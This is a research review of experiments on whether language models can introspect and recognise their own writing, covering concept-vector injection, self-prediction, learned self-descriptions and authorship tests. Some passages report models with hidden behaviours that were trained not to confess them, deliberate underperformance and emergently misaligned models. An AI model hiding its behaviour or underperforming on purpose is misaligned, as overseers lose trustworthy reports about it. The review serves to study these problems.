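Even a stored prediction can't always show whether a word in a reply was an accident. Claude could disown "bread" because a sentence about a clock made that answer very unlikely. If the tester had filled in a word Claude had given a 30% chance, the stored prediction would have supported that word too.

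## Reporting on earlier internal states

A model would have to draw on its internal states from when it wrote a text to recognise that text by memory. The forced-word experiment tested for this indirectly, by checking whether Claude accepted a word as its own. Researchers have also added something to a model's internal states and asked the model about it directly.

### Injected thoughts

In the best-known test, Lindsey tells a Claude model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

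The thought is a concept vector. One way to make it is to compare two prompts. For example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt, which left an "all caps" vector. For larger tests, Lindsey took 50 random words and made their vectors in the same way as the "bread" vector in the forced-word experiment. The program multiplies the vector $v$ by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the residual stream $h$ at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer:

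$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With the "all caps" vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting.

Another Claude model judged the responses, and a response had to meet four criteria to count as a success:

- The model says that it notices an injected thought.
- It names the right concept.
- It reports the thought before it mentions the concept.
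- The response is coherent.

The third criterion is needed because the vector also makes the model talk about the concept. In one failed trial, Opus denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. It could have inferred the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The base models Lindsey tested did no better than chance.

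Opus usually failed to detect weak injections. Sometimes it denied noticing a thought that was clearly affecting its response. With the "ocean" vector injected, for example, it followed its denial with "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections disrupted its responses. With the "dust" vector, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at higher strengths it often wrote gibberish.

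Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made "yes" more likely, but they didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Opus might also have claimed to notice a thought only as a way to bring up the concept. But it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it noticed nothing. Random vectors, which stand for no known concept, had to be much stronger to have any effect. Even then, Opus noticed only 9 out of 100, and the words it named showed no pattern.

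This experiment has a weakness as a test of memory because the vector is still present while the model answers, so the model could be noticing its present state rather than remembering an earlier one. When Lindsey injected a word only at the tokens of a sentence, as in the forced-word experiment, models that named the word must have drawn on earlier states. But a model can say the word that comes to mind without noticing that anything happened to those states.

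### A concept that exists only in the cache

*Latent Introspection* is the cleanest test of memory, because it asks about the injection after removing it:

1. The program adds a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while the network processes a user message and a fixed reply consisting of a pair of brackets.
2. It keeps the resulting cache and removes the vector.
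3. The user asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and the program starts the reply with "The answer is".
4. The researchers read off the probability that the next token is "yes".

The text is the same with and without an injection, and the model writes nothing while the vector is active, so any difference in its answer must come from the cache.

At first, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the first message. The document summarised Janus's argument that models can look back through the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this addition, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. These figures are averages over nine concepts.

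The document may have helped partly by being long, since the vector is applied to the whole first message and a longer message gives it more tokens to affect. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (vgel) compared the document with meaningless filler of the same length in an earlier version of the experiment. Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.76% to 53% with the document, and from 0.02% to 4.2% with the filler. The injection therefore multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 150 with the document and about 220 with the filler. For this concept at least, the document's advantage over the filler was that it made the model more likely to say "yes" even without the injection.

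The researchers also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and looked at which number it favoured. To do this they used the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to a vector from an intermediate layer. They measured success by mutual information, the amount by which the answer $Y$ reduces uncertainty about the injected concept $X$:

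$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so perfect identification would score 3.17 and random guessing would score 0. The model scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. A score of 1.05 bits is about as useful as a hint that narrows nine options to four or five. The best of the 24 prompts scored 1.66.

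The model was much better at identifying some injected concepts than others. With the document, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that concept was injected, but gave "cats" and "bread" less than 1% when they were injected. It also favoured "programming" when the researchers had injected something else, giving it 43% on average across all nine concepts.

The logit lens showed the probability of "yes" rising from about layer 48, approaching 100% around layer 60, and dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's answers can therefore omit information that was present a few layers earlier. However, vgel had found that "yes" also rises somewhat in the late layers without an injection, so the evidence is the difference between the two cases. The researchers suggest that post-training may have trained the model to deny unusual abilities, or that it defaults to "no"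 when a question is unlike anything in its training. They didn't test either idea.

The document had the opposite effect on a Llama model, as the balanced accuracies show:

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama gave "yes" a probability of 97% even when no concept had been injected. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies a probability of about 73% after an injection, so injecting a concept made Llama less likely to report one.

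### Detection or uncertainty?

*Latent Introspection* includes control questions unrelated to injections. Injecting a concept hardly affected the model's responses to questions with obvious answers. But on four questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, the shift was larger on these questions than on the one about injected thoughts. The researchers respond that the largest shift on the injection question was 39.1 points, that random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and that the model could partly identify the concept.

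In *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan offers a general explanation for such shifts. Injecting a vector may make a model less certain of its answer. Models normally answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts, so a less certain model answers "yes" more often, whether or not it has detected the injection.

Counting "yes" answers to control questions, as Lindsey did, can miss this effect. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20. A probability of 0.1% becomes 2%, which would be easy to miss in a small sample, but 12% becomes 73%. Sridharan therefore compared the underlying scores for "yes" and "no" in 14 open models. On average, injections shifted these scores no more for the question about injected thoughts than for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" However, some models shifted much more on the injection question and others much less. When the correct answer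 was "yes", injections pushed several models towards "no", as the explanation predicts, but pushed a few the other way.

This explanation fits Llama's fall from 97% to 73% well, but it fits the Qwen2.5-Coder results less well. When vgel injected "cat" with the document in place, the odds of "yes" rose about 150-fold on the injection question but only about fivefold on control questions with an obvious "no". Sridharan found that the firmest answers usually moved the most, but in vgel's test they moved the least. This comparison covers only one concept, and the control probabilities are so small that the fivefold figure is rough.

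Another way to deal with the problem is to ask a question where a general shift wouldn't produce the right answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections shifted the answers to the detection question and the factual questions by almost exactly the same amount ($r = 0.999$). They also showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues mention that Victor Godet also found that models could locate an injection.

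Uncertainty can't explain these scores, but they depended on injecting the vector in the first few layers. Both abilities fell to chance when the vector was injected past about layer 10. In the earliest layers, the residual stream contains little more than the identity of each token, so adding a vector there is rather like changing the words. The model may have found the injected sentence just by noticing a strange input, which would be little evidence that it can look back at what it had worked out from the sentence.

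### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the usable trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model falsely reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen correctly named the injected concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

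When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had a partial view of the concept, their mistakes should have resembled it.

In another experiment, the researchers switched off the vector at the end of the user's question. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection was in the later layers. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to come from the vector pushing the model towards the concept as it writes. Lindsey also considers the naming unsurprising once the model has noticed an injection. This affects how to interpret the 20% for Opus 4.1, since success there required both noticing the injection and naming the concept.

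Lederman and Mahowald raise the same objection to the list of nine concepts: the model's choices show that the injected concept still had an effect through the cache, but not that the model recognised it as injected. *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. A test by Sridharan gave a result consistent with it. When 14 models were asked whether they detected a thought about oceans, injecting "masquerades" moved them towards "yes" about as much as injecting "oceans" did.

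Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. At one such setting, Qwen still said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They believe that some of the detection is real because Qwen reported its own injections more often than it said yes to any of these other questions.

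Singh and colleagues used text to disturb the model, telling it that it was obsessed with some concept, without editing its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, Llama still tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to choose no manipulation. *Latent Introspection* contains a similar hint, because Qwen2.5-Coder did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. Its authors reply that they claim only that the model can report an intervention, and they leave open whether it could pass Singh and colleagues' test.

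One independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. It used two concepts and injected them between layers 70 and 100 of 126, close to the relative depth that had worked for Opus. Lederman and Mahowald did find detection in the same model, but their best results came from injecting at layer 30, and at layer 70 the model reported only 4.3% of injections. The failed attempt also counted a trial as a success only if it met all four of Lindsey's criteria, and it ran the model at reduced numerical precision. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that Llama can't detect injections, though it is good evidence that the best depth for Claude doesn't carry over to Llama.

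### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They broke the network's computation into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern, and found two groups involved in detection. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", which number in the hundreds of thousands, respond to disturbances in particular directions and suppress the gates. When enough evidence carriers are active, the default "No" weakens and the model can report a thought.

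When the researchers set the 200 strongest gates back to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, consistent with the separation Lederman and Mahowald had found.

The team also tested whether some vectors point in a "yes" direction. If they did, reversing a vector should remove its effect. The team took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, then its opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the full explanation. It doesn't rule out Sridharan's explanation, because a disturbance in either direction could make a model less certain. Many of the gate features are also active around negative answers in general, so a circuit that weakens them might affect other questions.

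The ability to detect injections appears during post-training. Among the published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each training stage, the base version and the version trained to imitate good replies both raised many false alarms and couldn't tell injections from controls. False alarms fell to about zero after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Post-training can also suppress the ability. Removing Gemma's internal direction for refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms, though the researchers think it mainly made the model report more assertively.

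Disabling whole attention layers had little effect on detection. That makes sense if the vector is still present where the model answers, because the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from earlier tokens. In the cached experiment, however, information about the injection can reach the answer only through attention, so the model must be doing something that the circuit in Gemma doesn't account for.

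### From planted concepts to ordinary writing

vgel and colleagues argue that if models can detect injected concepts, it stands to reason that they can access their naturally occurring activations too. They may well be able to, but detecting an injection is a different task from remembering having written something. An injection puts the network into a state that doesn't fit the text, and a model can notice the mismatch without knowing what caused it. In an ordinary conversation the states fit the text perfectly, so a detector of this kind has nothing to respond to, whether the model wrote the poem in front of it or somebody pasted it in.

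*Latent Introspection* includes one test without a planted concept. The researchers had a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder process the first turn, then gave its cache to the original model and asked the usual questions. The text was unchanged, but a different network had computed the earlier states. vgel's first write-up said the model could detect this swap, but the researchers no longer count the result as detection. In the later paper, which used more controls, the swap raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.8 percentage points on questions about the intervention and 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

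## Self-knowledge held in the weights

A model's weights are the only part of it that persists across conversations. At the start of a new chat, anything the model knows about itself must come from the weights or from the text in its context.

A network can only run its weights, not read them as it reads a document, but they could still provide self-knowledge in two ways. Training may have stored a fact about the model in the weights, which the model recites like any other fact. Or the model may work out what it would do in some situation by partly doing it, and then describe the result.

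### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test for self-knowledge that doesn't come from training data. They gave a model a prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the response it would give. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model could give the response itself by ignoring the question and continuing the sentence. The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

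Before being trained on their own behaviour, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could have come entirely from patterns in the examples. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B's responses with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's responses with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one model being more capable overall. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples.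 For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the start of their response internally and then using it to predict the property. This would explain why they failed on longer outputs, since a single pass may be enough to compute "Fuji" but not to write a film review and judge its sentiment. The advantage also did not extend to every short answer. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%.

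### The self or a close relative

A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, which could be the whole explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for similarity using 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. It measured which of two sentences, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, each model gave the higher probability, and also asked the model which was better. If a model can use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

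The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Even the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. These models had no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models had needed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

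They may be less opposed than they look. Suppose that every model answers questions about "your response" by working out its own response, and that it reports a yes-or-no property of that response correctly 80% of the time. A second model that agrees with the first on a share $s$ of questions would then predict the first model with accuracy

$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s)$$

The first model's accuracy is 56% on a model that agrees with it on 60% of questions and 74% on one that agrees on 90%. At $s = 1$, the model is predicting itself, and its accuracy is 80%. This falls on the same line as its accuracy on other models, so a test for an extra advantage in self-prediction would find nothing, even though every model was using its own computation.

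A better test would train two nearly identical models on the same facts about one of them, the target, then ask both to predict the target's behaviour on new questions where the two models behave differently. If both predicted it equally well, the facts would have been enough. If the target predicted its own answers correctly while the other model gave its own answers instead of the target's, each would be running its own computation.

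Binder and colleagues did something close to this. They took a GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model were only repeating facts learned in self-prediction training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. The accuracy is low, but this is better evidence for self-simulation than the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama.

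Self-simulation is a modest kind of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues accept that it uses privileged access, but point out that the model needn't represent anything about its own states. It can work out "Fuji" and then pick a letter, much as it would answer any two-step question.

A model might have access to more than its likely response, such as what its internal vectors represent. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe vectors taken from inside Llama 3.1 8B and inserted into each model's input. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first compares descriptions of individual features with reference descriptions, and the second measures how well descriptions of whole activation vectors predict where those vectors are active.

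| Model giving the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with vectors aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did much better than Qwen but about the same as Llama 3 8B, its close relative. Li and colleagues take the results overall as evidence of privileged access, and they also report that descriptions improve as the describing model's activations become more similar to the target's. Llama 3 8B's comparable performance suggests that the advantage comes from similar internal representations, which a closely related model can also have.

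Later comparisons have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer did. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, without special training. The first study took its comparison explanations only from other model families, and the second compared models from different developers, so similarity rather than self-knowledge could explain both results.

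In three studies, no model clearly knew more about itself than a very similar model did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when it trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and each other's. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers would be correct. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models predicted which considerations their forecasts would depend on, and self-knowledge gave an advantage of about one percentage point.

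Song and colleagues also found that four GPT and Gemini models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models did. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge in the weights, because temperature affects the network only through the words the program samples.

### Tendencies that nobody described

Self-prediction concerns one prompt at a time, but Betley and colleagues asked whether a model can also report a general tendency. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without describing the behaviour. In a new conversation with no examples, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

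The models could have arrived at this description without examining how they choose. Training on risky choices might make a model play a bolder character, which would change both its choices and how it describes itself. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, and those models described their code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that a 2025 study recovered this kind of self-awareness by adding a single vector to the model, which fits the idea that one broad shift changes both behaviour and self-description.

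A follow-up, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), looked at models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. The models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions moved back towards normal when further training corrected the behaviour. So the descriptions weren't fixed phrases, although a change of character would produce the same pattern.

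Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made it much harder to guess the right description from a character. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with its own type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each decision-maker had five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option $o$ with the higher total

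$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of −30, and the other attributes are equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet gets 54 − 24 = 30 points. One that scores 0.5 for light and 0.1 for quiet gets 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth chooses the brighter flat.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each learned from 5,000 such choices, 50 per decision-maker, which never mentioned the attribute weights. The researchers used another 5,000 choices to estimate the attribute weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each decision-maker and say how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

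| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, reporting on the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports on other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The practice also helped with preferences that nobody had trained into the models. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

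The models must have learned the random weights in training, since they couldn't have guessed them from common sense or inferred them from their own choices, which weren't in the context. But they may have stored a summary they could later report while they were learning to choose, and Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether any introspection took place. The summary might even describe Macbeth's preferences rather than the model's own.

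Binder's definition of introspection excludes any fact that another model could report after learning from the same data. This may well exclude Macbeth's weights, because anyone could estimate them from his choices. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same examples, so a useful control would be to compare each model's reports with the other's actual weights. If the reports matched the other model's weights as well as the model's own, they would show only knowledge of the shared training data.

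### Knowing about AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested what models know about tendencies they already have. They measured the behaviour of 12 model versions on nine evaluations, including how often a model under pressure gives up a correct answer in different school subjects. Each model then predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

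When models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, and was 0.28 when they saw the questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. A model's predictions about itself after seeing the questions also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Asking a model about itself did make it predict less harmful behaviour than it predicted for AI agents in general.

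Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small one. Some of the evaluations also left little room for self-knowledge to help. For example, largely the same school subjects are hard for different models, so a good general understanding of AI assistants is nearly enough to predict which subjects a given model will find hard.

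Blandfort and Pawar then repeated Binder's training on four open models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that the start of a response exists in the network's activations during one pass, so training only has to connect it to the answer. On this account, no single pass represents how often the model does something across hundreds of situations. The weights produce that rate but contain no statement of it, so training can only add it as a separate fact. This hypothesis fits Binder's failures with longer responses.

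### Learning the description

Binder and colleagues give "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a true self-report that probably involves no introspection, because developers are likely to put the sentence in the training data or the prompt. A model can learn descriptions of its behaviour in the same way. Suppose a developer notices that a model writes its animal poems in couplets and trains it on articles that mention this. When asked about its style, the model will correctly answer that it uses couplets. It would have learned to give the same answer if the developer had been mistaken and the model wrote free verse.

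A tester can check whether a model's self-report depends on its behaviour or is memorised by changing the behaviour without teaching the model a new description. A report that depends on the behaviour should change, while a memorised one should stay the same. Training on self-descriptions can itself create a mismatch between description and behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, teaching models their own measured rates also changed those rates, so a model could learn an accurate description of how it had behaved before that training.

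Training a model to describe itself doesn't always just teach it to recite a description. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B with known habits, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each variant describe its own habit. Because the adapter is the same for every variant, the differences between the descriptions must come from the variants' own weights.

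The researchers tested the adapter on 56 other models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once, though the adapter had not been trained on models like these. The reports were unreliable, however. In a test for deliberate underperformance, 15.8% of responses from comparable models without that habit still reported something similar. The adapter also produced fewer correct reports when the habit had been in the model throughout the adapter's training (8% to 10% of responses, instead of 22% to 26%). It may partly have learned to report what was new about a variant.

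### "I would write that"

Even with perfect knowledge of this kind, a model couldn't identify what it had written. Binder and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. With perfect self-knowledge, it would predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". Shown the word "bear" a week later, it could report that it gives that answer about 30% of the time. It couldn't determine whether it had given that answer the week before, because answering doesn't change the weights.

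Every running copy of the model also has the same weights, so all the copies could truthfully say "I would write that" about a poem that only one of them wrote. If the developer retrains the model, the new version might correctly say that it would never write such a poem, even though an earlier version with the same name wrote one.

Developers could put records of past conversations into the training data, and a model might then learn that it had written a particular poem. It would know this the way people know their date of birth, because someone told them. A different model could learn the same fact from the same records, and a model would learn a false claim from a forged record just as well.

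## Training data that would teach or show self-recognition

Records of past conversations could teach a model that it wrote particular texts. A model can recognise its writing without such records only if it has learned what distinguishes that writing from other people's. The same data rarely both improves this ability and shows whether a model has it. Ordinary chat training, for example, seems to improve a model's reaction to its own text, but chat transcripts are very poor evidence that the model recognises that text.

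### What each stage of post-training adds

OLMo-3 32B is an open model with a version from each stage of its training. G. and Lindsey had each version read its own replies and those of five other chat models, and compared its entropy on them. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions.

| Version | Own text in the assistant's message | Own text in the user's message or without markers |
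|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After imitating good replies | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy than on other models' text |
| After learning from preferred and rejected replies | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower still | Lower still, with the largest gain here |

The effect appeared before the model had learned from its own writing. In the imitation and preference stages, it learned from replies that already existed. It wrote replies and learned from their scores only in reinforcement learning. G. and Lindsey find the early appearance surprising and say they have no complete explanation. They suggest a cascade in which training makes the model more confident within the assistant's message, so it gives the tokens it writes there higher probability, which lowers its entropy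 further.

Imitation may explain part of the puzzle. A model that learns to imitate a set of replies ends up writing similar ones, so by the end of training the borrowed text resembles its own. This would also fit the effect appearing first in the assistant's message, which is usually the only part where developers train the model's predictions.

Both the reader and the text changed from one version to the next, which weakens the comparison. If a later version wrote more formulaic replies, its entropy on them would be lower even if it had become no better at recognising them. Having every version read every other version's replies would help separate the two effects. The results also don't show which stage teaches a model to answer a question about authorship, since explicit answers seem to use a different mechanism.

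Reinforcement learning could still teach self-recognition, which imitation can't. St. Amand and colleagues point out that recognising its own text might help a model resist attacks that insert false assistant messages, or work with others on a shared task. If so, rewarding a model for doing either well could also reward recognition.

Later training can also remove the ability. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice. In all but one case, this training reduced the models' ability to pick out their own summaries to about chance, although the examples had nothing to do with authorship. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still mostly answered "Who are you?" correctly,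 so a model can fail to recognise its own writing even when it can correctly say which model it is.

### Training on the question itself

A more direct method is to train a model on questions about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on their summary test, in which a model picks its own summary from a pair, using 500 articles for training and another 500 for testing. They did this separately for two collections, XSum (one-sentence summaries) and CNN/DailyMail (three or four short highlights per article). The table gives GPT-3.5's average confidence in its own summary, where 50% is chance.

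| Training | Tested on XSum | Tested on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 48.1% |
| Authorship, 10 XSum examples | 67.4% | 48.9% |
| Authorship, 500 XSum examples | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| Authorship, 500 CNN/DailyMail examples | 76.4% | 95.9% |
| Choosing the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 57.4% | 16.9% |

Much of the improvement carried over from one collection to the other, so the model had learned more than the look of one format.

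The last row, from a control copy that learned to choose the longer summary, is a reason for caution. When the researchers asked this copy which CNN/DailyMail summary it had written, it apparently kept choosing the longer one, and its confidence in its own fell to 17%, presumably because GPT-3.5's highlights were usually shorter. If so, always choosing the shorter summary would have scored about 83%. Length can't explain the carry-over to XSum, however, because the same control copy scored 57% there, so a model that had only learned to choose the shorter text would have done worse than chance.

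The length-trained copy also kept choosing longer summaries when asked which one it preferred, with only 19% confidence in its own. St. Amand and colleagues found that training models to recognise their own text made them prefer it, by a median of 25 percentage points when the models compared two texts. Recognition may have caused that preference, but a model that has learned to pick one kind of text may also keep picking it whatever the question is.

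GPT-3.5's improvement was much smaller when it saw one summary at a time. For this test, Panickssery and colleagues divided the model's confidence that it had written its own summary by the sum of its confidence for that summary and for the other author's. After training on XSum, the score against human summaries rose from 58% to 78%, but the score against GPT-4's rose only from 50% to 52%. Against Claude 2, whose summaries weren't in the training data, it rose from 51% to 60%. GPT-3.5 had therefore mostly learned to tell its text from human text, with a smaller improvement against a new AI author.

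According to the paper's summary, Llama 2 also exceeded 90% accuracy after training, but the detailed results don't support this. None of the Llama 2 versions trained on authorship had an average confidence above 80%. The tables are also inconsistent about which collection the version trained on 500 XSum examples did better on.

St. Amand and colleagues trained three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, with 20 passes over about 100 examples of each type of text, half written by the model and half by others. Training on open-ended conversations in one format generally improved accuracy in formats the model hadn't been trained on, such as single texts instead of pairs, or texts in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, though the size of the improvement varied between models.

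Tagade and colleagues trained models to recognise authorship using 2,000 pairs of XSum summaries, one in each pair by the model and the other by Claude 2.1. They wanted to know whether this training would protect a model's character, and they say that their results don't depend on whether the task involves real self-knowledge. GPT-4.1 ended up less harmful on all four of their measures when it had the authorship training before the harmful training. Authorship training after the harmful training also helped, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general-knowledge questions.

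These pairs may not teach self-recognition, because the other author was always Claude 2.1. A model could learn what Claude's summaries look like and choose the other one. Testing on CNN/DailyMail articles, as Tagade and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because Claude's summaries of those articles may have the same style. Testing with authors who weren't in the training pairs would rule it out.

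**Turning an internal signal into an answer.** The program of Zhou and colleagues, which classifies a text and edits the model's answer to match, needs labelled texts too, but it doesn't train the model. From 400 of the model's own texts and 400 by another author, it finds the 64 main directions in the model's final vectors for each group, $V_s$ for self and $V_o$ for other. It then measures how much of a new text's vector $h$ lies along each set of directions, and attributes the text to the model if

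$$\lVert V_s^{\top}h\rVert > \lVert V_o^{\top}h\rVert$$

With Qwen3 8B, this method gave 99.5% accuracy against human text and 94.3% against ChatGPT, but only 73.5% against a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B and 65.7% against Llama. Zhou and colleagues report that directions learned from ChatGPT's texts also helped with authors whose texts the method hadn't used.

The weights stay the same, so without the outside program the model goes back to its old answers. In the experiment, a few hundred labelled texts were enough to find a usable boundary in the model's vectors. Testing whether the model could learn to use that boundary on its own would require fine-tuning.

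### Why ordinary transcripts prove little

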